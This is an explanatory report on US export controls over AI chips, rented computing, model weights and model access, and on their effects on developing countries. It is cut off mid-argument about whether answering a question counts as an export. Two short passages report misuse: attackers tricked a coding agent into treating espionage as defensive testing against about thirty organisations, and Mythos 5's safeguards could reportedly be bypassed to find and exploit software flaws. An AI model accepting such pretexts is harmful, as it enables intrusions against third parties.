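# Export controls on advanced AI and access for developing countries

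## What can be controlled, who supplies it and why exports are restricted

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send goods, software, technology or services abroad or to provide them to foreign persons. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2018 the United States has extended them in stages to advanced computer chips, and in 2026 it applied them to the use of particular AI models. Most developing countries are recipient countries, meaning they depend on foreign suppliers for advanced AI, so a decision by the US or Chinese government can determine what their hospitals and software firms can buy.

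### Four things that can cross a border

A developer trains an AI model by processing huge amounts of text and images on thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Similar chips then run the finished model for users. Export rules can apply at four points in this process, and how much control they give differs at each.

| What crosses the border | Count | Copy | Inspect | Recall |
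|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, unit by unit | Only with an advanced factory | Yes, on site | Hardly, after delivery |
| Rented computing power | Yes, in hours of chip time | Nothing to copy | In part: the customer and the volume, less so the purpose | Future hours only |
| Model weights | Not after publication | Yes, at almost no cost | Not in someone else's hands | No |
| Use of a running model | Yes, request by request | The answers, not the model | Yes, through the supplier's logs | Future use only |

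Chips are the easiest to police because so few firms can make them. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the American firms Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that train AI models, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC leads in making chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, which cost $220 million or more each. Controls are weakest after the sale, because a buyer can resell a chip or move it. Diversion is the transfer of a lawfully exported item to a user or country that was not allowed to have it.

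A company that cannot buy chips can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider. The customer sends in data and gets back results while the hardware stays in the provider's building, so the transaction does not pass through customs. The provider knows who pays the bill, though a front company can hide the real customer. The provider can also end the contract, but by then the customer may have trained a model on the rented machines and downloaded the weights.

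A model's weights, also called parameters, are learned numbers stored in a file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary electronics shop. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download; the developer of a closed model keeps them private. A model that size is much easier to download than to run. Running it for many users takes a data centre full of advanced chips or an account with a cloud provider, so rules on chips still matter to a country that relies on free models.

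Most people who use AI hold neither chips nor weights. They type into a chatbot, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the supplier's computers. This gives the supplier a great deal of control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article that has not been peer reviewed, points out that a producing state can have this access withdrawn in days, as happened in June 2026 when a US directive led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Monitoring use is less reliable than cutting off access. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into treating the job as defensive security testing and had aimed it at roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic found the campaign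 through its logs, but a few of the intrusions succeeded.

### How an export control works

American law matters most here because American firms supply most of the chips and many of the leading closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the main body of rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A hosting company in Nairobi might, for example, order servers from an assembler in Malaysia that contain chips made in Taiwan to a Californian design.

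The assembler must first determine whether US export regulations apply to the servers. The regulations cover goods of US origin wherever they are, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content. They also cover certain "foreign direct products", which are goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant that is a product of American technology. A Taiwanese chip can fall into this last group if engineers designed it with American software or if the factory uses American machines. If the regulations apply, sending the servers from Malaysia to Kenya is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and may need a US licence even if the servers have never been in the United States.

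The Commerce Control List gives each listed item a code, which together with the destination determines whether the seller needs a licence. In the code 3A001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Most ordinary goods under the regulations are not on the list, and most of those can be exported without a licence.

Two further checks can override that answer. The end-user check concerns who will receive the item. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy without one, so a server that needs no licence for Kenya in general might need one for a particular Kenyan buyer. The end-use check concerns the item's purpose, such as work on missiles or nuclear devices. Licence conditions still bind the parties after delivery. The regulations also forbid anyone to service goods exported in breach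 of them, which is one of the few ways a government can still control a chip that has left the country.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the regulations count that as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The country is determined by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and the rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software. Export controls can therefore restrict what an AI developer shares with its own foreign staff, even within the same office.

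The regulations do not cover published software and information, with some exceptions, so they are hard to use against open-weight models.

### From prohibition to open release

The strictest control is a total prohibition, which forbids a class of transfers and offers no licence. A licence is official permission for a controlled transfer, and an applicant's chances depend heavily on the policy officials follow when reviewing applications. They may review case by case, weighing each application on its facts, or apply a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. A presumption of denial can come close to a ban in practice, but officials can still approve a transfer without changing the rule.

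Managed access is looser: the supplier offers a model as a service to users it has vetted, but keeps the weights and can limit or withdraw use. Open release is the loosest arrangement, because anyone may download the weights.

Some of these options are easier to reverse than others. A government can relax a ban next year, but nobody can take back a published model, so a cautious official has a decent reason to start with strict controls and loosen them later. For a recipient country, that permanence is an advantage, because a downloaded copy is the only form of supply that no foreign government or company can switch off.

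### Two reasons to restrict

Export restrictions can serve two different purposes, which people often confuse. The first is to deny a capability because the exporting government fears that the buyer, or someone further down the chain, could use it against that government or third parties. The June 2026 directive had this purpose, since the stated worry was that the models could be used for cyber attacks.

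The second purpose is to protect the importer from a hazardous product. Under the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on hazardous waste, a firm may ship such waste to another member state only after that state has received notice of the shipment and agreed to it in writing.

Export controls on chips and the waste treaty can look similar on paper, but the importing state's consent has a different effect in each. Its agreement makes a waste shipment lawful under the treaty, whereas Kenya's government could not overcome an American refusal to sell chips by agreeing to accept them. A buyer who is refused a useful product also has good reason to look for another seller. A state that has avoided a shipment of toxic waste mostly has no reason to seek one elsewhere, although a local dealer who stood to profit might.

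AI can raise both concerns, sometimes in the same product. The World Bank describes a medical decision tool in Nigeria that tended to recommend more laboratory tests than were appropriate, because it reflected practice in high-income countries. That flaw puts patients in the importing country at risk, and a licensing rule meant to keep hacking tools from hostile states would not fix it. So when an exporting government describes a restriction as protection for poorer countries, it matters who would suffer the harm and whether those countries had any say.

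### Who supplies advanced AI

About 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index first published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure is based on data that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, so it may lag behind the current building boom. The United States has much the larger share, with almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters located there as of May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

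Counting clusters by location understates American reach, because many clusters elsewhere run on American chips. Nvidia alone supplies processors for 45% of the government-backed computing projects that CNAS tracks around the world. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that countries building with American help decide how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, but the underlying advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control.

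Newcomers will find it hard to enter the market. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the annual output of Argentina or South Africa. Skilled people and investors also cluster where the leading firms already are.

China also dominates the supply of some raw materials used in chips. In 2025 it produced 99% of the world's gallium and 69% of its rare earths, and it has imposed export controls on rare earths and the technology for processing them. Some developing countries also have important minerals, but mining alone gives them little leverage. Guinea has the largest reserves of bauxite, the ore that yields almost all gallium as a by-product, but in 2022 it sent 81.5% of its bauxite exports to China because it lacks the means to process the ore.

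Below the top rank, the supply of models is less concentrated than the supply of hardware. The World Bank counted at least 94 companies that produced more than 250 foundation models (large models on which others build applications) between 2018 and 2024. Over half of these models were released under some form of open licence. American and Chinese companies still made virtually all of the top-ranked ones, and the open share of notable new models has been falling since 2020. A government that wants to withhold the best model therefore has only a handful of firms to deal with, but it is probably too late to withhold all capable models.

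### Who uses AI, and what else limits access

Export controls can only remove access that people would otherwise have, which is still limited in the poorest countries. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap across whole populations is wider because a smaller share of people in poorer countries are online. These figures cover only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, and are well over a year old.

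Business surveys are more encouraging. In Kenya and Nigeria, the share of formal firms with at least five employees that used AI rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, roughly the American rate. These figures exclude informal businesses, where most people in poorer countries work, and don't measure how much each firm uses AI.

Export law can explain very little of the gap in ChatGPT use. In most low-income countries, no American rule stopped an ordinary person from opening an account in April 2025. The obstacles were more basic. As of 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet connection. In the same region, 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, which rules out most uses of a chatbot.

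Price remains an obstacle even though using AI has become much cheaper. Processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) at the level of the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. But the lower price is for 2022-level performance and does not cover a smartphone, a data plan or someone who knows how to fit the tool into a business. Firms that have not adopted AI still give lack of knowledge and high cost as their main reasons.

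Language also limits access because a few languages dominate training data, and public services in poorer countries report a shortage of tools in the languages their citizens speak. Some products get around some barriers to access. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks, and in one evaluation pupils gained nearly a year of learning for about five dollars each. Some similar services run offline on the phone. Others send each message to a large model in a distant data centre, so a pupil with an old phone may depend on a foreign supplier's decisions as much as a software company does.

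## Licences, quotas and country tiers for AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operates. After that, a supplier needed a licence to ship these chips to a Chinese firm's branch in Malaysia, but not to a Malaysian firm.

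BIS has since issued three rules. One set quotas for most of the world, but BIS never enforced it. Another lets officials consider some chip sales to China case by case. The newest, in force since 19 November 2026, covers companies that rent chips as well as those that buy them.

### How the rules measure computing power

All three rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a manufacturer could make the same chip look faster or slower by choosing a different length. Multiplying by the bit length mostly removes that difference.

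Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that people in the industry still use as a unit for measuring computing capacity, is an example. Nvidia's specification lists about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it lists about 1,979 trillion, which gives almost the same TPP, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which rely on a shortcut for data with many zeros, but these figures don't count under the regulations.

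The strictest controls begin at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's. They also cover a chip with only 1,600 TPP if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the limit by wiring together many small, efficient chips.

Dividing the main figures in the rules by 15,824 turns them into numbers of H100s.

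| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| 2025 rule: default cap per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,924 |
| 2025 rule: approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,003 |
| 2025 rule: approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,020 |
| November 2026 rule: computing power rented to restricted companies | 12,000,000 | 758 |

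The 2025 limits are close to the combined TPP of round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably chose a number of chips and multiplied. The country cap of 790 million TPP, for example, is roughly 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, or 791.2 million. Because the limits are set in computing power rather than chips, it takes fewer newer chips to reach them. Nvidia's later B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them exceed the 12 million mark.

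### The 2025 rule: quotas for most of the world

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement depending on the destination. It also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

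Eighteen allies got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments worked to prevent diversion and whose firms would use AI to advance shared security interests. The list included no low-income countries and left out several members of the European Union.

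The most restricted tier covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. Besides China, Iran and North Korea, Country Group D:5 includes Afghanistan, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 2025 rule kept the presumption of denial for these destinations.

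All other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and most other developing countries, were in the middle tier. Buyers there had three ways to get chips.

The easiest exception to use was the one for small orders, which let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A university or hospital would rarely want more. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor.

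The seller needed a licence for larger orders, and BIS would count the chips against the country's cap of 790 million TPP. The cap applied to the combined total installed from 2025 to 2027. A government could get up to twice as much by giving Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. Sellers also had to attach a firm purchase order to each application, which would have made it harder to reserve quota for nonexistent customers.

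The biggest buyers could apply for approval as a "validated end user", which required them to meet security conditions and undergo a review by several US agencies. BIS offered two versions. One, the national authorisation, let a company build up computing power in one country under a limit that rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. These chips did not count against the country cap, so by 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times the default cap shared by all the unapproved buyers in its country.

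The universal authorisation let companies from the United States and the 18 allies build data centres almost anywhere, but they could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside that group of countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while Malaysian firms without an authorisation shared about 50,000.

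BIS wanted a worldwide licence requirement because controlling exports only to listed countries left a gap. Chinese companies had reportedly bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and a worldwide requirement would let officials see where chips went. The caps would still allow buyers to develop models short of the frontier. Large authorised data centres would stay about a year behind the size BIS expected the most advanced training to need, and the table of quarterly limits let companies plan three years ahead. BIS did not newly restrict the use of American models through apps and APIs, so a Kenyan software company could have kept using them even if Kenya had run out of quota.

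The uniform cap was the weak point. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same default allowance as Malta. Unless it negotiated an increase, a country from which no chips had been smuggled also had the same allowance as one where smuggling was common. Most of the poorest countries would probably never have come near the limit, because they lack the electricity and money for 50,000 H100s. The cap mattered far more to countries that hoped to become regional computing centres.

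Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, but that month the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule burdened companies and would damage relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused some confusion. In June 2026 BIS had to confirm that its promise not to enforce the 2025 rule did not cover sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains. Those sales still needed a licence under an older requirement.

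### January 2026: case-by-case review for China

While most countries were waiting for a replacement, the administration made it easier to sell some chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy applies to chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 but better memory. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, at about 20,900 TPP.

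The seller has to meet a long list of conditions. It must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or use up factory capacity needed for their chips. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Iran and Russia.

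An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must go there first to qualify. Shipments from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

BIS argued that these terms would preserve American leadership and stop exports from giving China more capability or supply than the United States has. Nvidia has long argued for such sales on commercial grounds, saying that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will build on Chinese ones instead.

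Critics can use BIS's earlier findings against the policy. In the 2025 rule, the agency repeated its view that even small quantities of advanced chips could help military and intelligence services in countries of concern, and an H200 has more than three times the computing power at which the strictest controls begin. Washington would probably also struggle to verify a Chinese buyer's promises about remote users after delivery. A seller can meet every condition and still be refused a licence. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, which is a modest workload for the agency, but each application takes the company a lot of work.

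The policy also treats poor countries under arms embargoes more strictly than China. A Chinese cloud company can have its H200 order considered on the merits, but an order from a hospital in Haiti or a university in the Democratic Republic of the Congo still faces a presumption of denial. Probably no one considers the university the greater threat to American security, but the exception covers only China and Macau.

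### November 2026: rented computing power

By 2026 the biggest gap in the controls was that Chinese companies, which could not easily buy the best chips, could apparently rent them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary in the National Law Review, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. Data centres there were serving Chinese customers, and some chips were probably being sent on to China.

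BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) responds with two separate licence requirements. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, small-order exception, data-centre authorisations and control on model weights. (Readers who look up the text will find "Super Intelligence" wherever they expect "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the term.)

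**The data-centre control** applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That limit is equivalent to about 759 H100s. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, but not systems that generate content.

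The supplier must also ask the data centre what checks it has done on its own clients, including whether companies from restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The law firm Holland & Knight points out in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the control can apply even without direct rental, such as when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company.

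These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. Officials will review applications case by case.

**The five-country requirement** means that a licence is now needed to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. BIS imposed it because it thinks the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Officials decide applications case by case. They consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced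 AI Computing Power*. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, but they are still subject to the data-centre control.

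Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but no licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved entities. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), this treatment results from changes that BIS made in July 2026. The same article counts about 45 countries where a licence is now needed whoever the buyer is, up from about 40 before the rule.

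### Two data centres in Malaysia

Two hypothetical data centres stand side by side in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Each orders 2,000 H100s, or 31.6 million TPP, from the same supplier. A Malaysian company owns one and an American company owns the other.

| Planned use | Malaysian-owned | US-owned |
|---|---|---|
| All customers are Malaysian | Licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| A Chinese company rents 600 H100s (9.5 million TPP) | Licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
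| A Chinese company rents 800 H100s (12.7 million TPP) | Licence under both requirements | Licence under the data-centre control |

The Malaysian company needs a licence because of where its data centre is and who owns it, even if every customer is a local hospital, while the American company can rent several hundred chips to a Chinese customer without one. Ownership therefore matters more than the customer until rental to Chinese companies passes 12 million TPP, when both data centres face the same control.

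However, BIS now says its October 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company was the main remote user, meaning it used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If the American data centre had only 1,000 H100s and rented 600 to a Chinese company, it would be under the 12 million limit but could still need a licence under the 2023 rule.

Small buyers in the five countries may be worse off than under the 2025 rule. A Malaysian university could have bought eight H100s under that rule's small-order exception. BIS has abolished the exception, so the university now appears to need a licence to buy them.

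The rule also burdens local chip designers. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that many designs fall under the strictest controls, and BIS has left designers in the five countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Brazilian start-up could therefore face American export controls before it has a chip to sell.

### The dispute over the November rule

BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from renting computers to get round restrictions on buying them. This is a fair point, because a company that wants to train a model needs computing power, and it doesn't much matter whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor. Supporters can also argue that the rule is better targeted than the 2025 one, because most countries no longer face a quota and small rentals need no licence anywhere unless the restricted customer is the main user.

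The legal objections are serious, though. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since nothing was shipped to the user. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. If a court agrees that a new law was needed, the part of the rule that regulates data-centre operators would be the most vulnerable. The requirement for the five countries is much easier to defend legally because it concerns shipments of goods.

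Critics also object to BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already restricted renting to Chinese customers. Many companies believed such rentals were legal, and BIS is now inviting those that broke the rule under its new interpretation to report themselves. The National Law Review commentary mocks the idea that the restriction had been in place for years without being noticed.

The rule's authorship has added to the doubts. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." That does not make the rule unlawful, but companies that need guidance must get it from officials who did not draft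 the text.

BIS has not said what would persuade it to license a data centre with Chinese customers, or what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no answer by February. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says it is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and mentions recent remarks by the president about restricting American companies' data centres abroad. If those remarks become policy, the exemption for US-owned facilities could lose much of its value.

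The rule had not changed by 2 December, when the law firm Dechert published *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The first monthly reports were due on 1 December. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can finish under the old rules until 21 December. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

### Predictability, paperwork and low-risk countries

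The 2025 rule was the most predictable as written, because a company in Kenya or India could look up how many chips its country could have and what it would take to get more. The two 2026 rules give precise technical thresholds but leave the decision to officials once a licence is necessary. However, the 2025 rule's three-year plan lasted only four months, and a detailed rule is useful to investors only if they expect it to stay in force.

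Uncertainty about a licence raises a data centre's costs even if the licence is eventually granted. Developers have to order chips, sign up customers and borrow money long before the data centre earns anything. Dechert warns lenders that a late or refused licence can affect a project's revenue, the value of its collateral and its ability to repay its debts. Banks are likely to charge for that risk, or to prefer a nearby American-owned project that doesn't need a licence.

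The paperwork falls on different parties under each policy. The 2025 rule would have involved BIS in chip sales worldwide, with certificates for small orders and lengthy reviews for large data centres. The China policy affects a small number of sellers. The November rule requires fewer licences than a worldwide system would, but suppliers everywhere must ask about their customers' customers. A big cloud company has lawyers to handle this, but a small operator in Nairobi may have to explain its client list to a foreign supplier, and its existing contracts may not give it the right to ask clients for the information.

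The effect on a developing country that poses no particular diversion risk depends on which list it is on. Kenya would have had a cap in 2025. Under the November rule, a Kenyan buyer needs no licence for chips that serve local customers, so Kenya is better off as long as it stays off the list of diversion risks. Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries have lost the small-order exception and now face a licence requirement that can burden a careful local company as much as a smuggler. The poor countries under arms embargoes have gained almost nothing from any of the three designs.

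A fairer version of the November rule would not be hard to draft. BIS could restore a small-order exception in the five countries and give local companies that accept inspections and report their customers the same treatment American companies get automatically. The UAE's list of approved entities already works a little like this. The 2025 rule also offered local companies a route to approval, which was one of its better ideas, but BIS abolished that route along with the caps.

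## Export controls on AI models and on their use from abroad

Besides setting chip quotas, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but left foreigners free to use those models online. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that barred foreigners from using two of its models, and the letter stayed in force for 18 days. BIS removed the rule's control on weights in November, having never enforced it. Nobody has yet settled whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question counts as an export.

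### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS classified model weights as computer technology under their own code on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the code covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. 25,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take about 117 days to reach that threshold, a training run only the largest developers could afford.

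BIS wanted to control weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It worried, for example, that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give a non-expert working instructions for making a weapon.

The control did not apply to open-weight models or, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes, to any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had passed the threshold. Restricting exports of such a model would achieve little, because anyone could download a better one.

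The lower limit of the control could therefore move. When the rule came out, no known open-weight model had used more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold alone decided which closed models needed a licence. But if a Chinese laboratory had later published an open-weight model stronger than an American company's second-best one, the American model would have immediately dropped out of the control. This stopped the rule from protecting obsolete models, but it also let foreign competitors shrink its coverage. It would probably have caused arguments too, because power is harder to measure than the number of operations, and one model can be better than another at programming but worse at chemistry.

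A developer needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the limit to any country. BIS would presume denial if the recipient's headquarters were outside the United States and the 18 favoured allies. American and allied companies could store weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. Google, for example, could have kept a model in a secure data centre in Nairobi, but BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence to send a copy to a Kenyan company.

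The control also covered weights that developers trained abroad on chips made with American technology. An Indian company that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the model to Brazil.

BIS let American and allied companies share controlled technology with their permanent foreign employees, and it continued to allow use through apps and APIs. The June 2026 letter initially allowed neither.

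The control's status was uncertain for most of its existence, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but left the text in place. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review warned that officials could revive the control on weights without notice. The article also reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS deleted the control, 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

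### June 2026: the Anthropic directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show powerful models to the government before release. Officials would have up to 30 days to review a model, mainly for its hacking abilities. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the order expressly created no mandatory licence or permit. Anthropic showed the government its new model early and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

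On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was essentially the same model with added safeguards for public use. In April it had given a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies. Some accounts, including Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's, call the April model Mythos 5, which makes the government's reaction look much slower than it was.

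Three days after the June release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter, which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for particular transfers. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter treated use through an API as a transfer. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

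Press reports traced the letter to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards. Anyone who did so could use the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The facts were still in dispute two weeks later, as Duque noted in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* (2026).

Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5, the version without the public safeguards, to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Ordinary users still could not use Fable 5.

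Lutnick lifted the directive for both models on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Later that month, the National Law Review article reported that only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5, so lifting the directive had not opened that model to foreign users.

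| | 2025 control on weights | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending closed weights abroad | Giving a foreign person the model or the use of it |
| Which models | Closed models above the threshold and ahead of the best open one | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Foreign employees | Exempt at US and allied companies | Included, with exemptions for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Use through an API | No new restriction | Included |
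| Text | Published | Private |
| Enforcement | None | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Under American export law, people generally count as foreign unless they are US citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees. How the letter applied to a user therefore depended on legal status, not location. A Kenyan student in Boston on a visa was a foreign person, but an American tourist in Nairobi was not.

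An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location. None of these proves citizenship, and customers can disguise their location by routing the connection through another country. To apply the letter accurately, Anthropic would have had to check every user's identity documents and stop people from sharing accounts.

Business customers are even harder to check. A software company sends requests through the API on behalf of its own users, whom Anthropic never deals with. An American hospital might use a scheduling tool that runs on Fable 5 and was written by a company with engineers in Toronto. Anthropic would have needed both the company and the hospital to check their own staff. This would probably have taken months, since it meant changing contracts and software.

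A filter that caught 99% of foreign users would still have missed 10,000 in every million, and on the government's reading each of them would have received an unlicensed export. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users on short notice, which is easy to believe given the 90-minute deadline. Switching the models off was the only response certain to comply.

The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so it can comply with a similar order. The second letter avoided most of the problem by exempting organisations together with their foreign staff. A supplier can check a list of organisations much more easily than every user's passport.

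The choice also matters to a university in Ghana, because a rule based on nationality would treat its staff as foreign however good its security is. A rule based on organisations would at least let it try to get on the list.

### Is answering a question an export?

The letter is lawful only if an AI model is an item under the export regulations, answering a foreign user counts as exporting or transferring the model, and the legal provisions the letter cited cover users worldwide. If the government is wrong about any of these, the order has no legal basis as applied to ordinary foreign users.

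The government's strongest argument is that a model is an item. The regulations cover commodities, software and technology, and an unpublished model seems to consist of software and technology. In the 2025 rule, BIS described AI models as software programs and classified their weights as technology.

But Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not say what that item was. The word "models" has been in the regulatory definition since at least 1996, so it can't have referred to chatbots.

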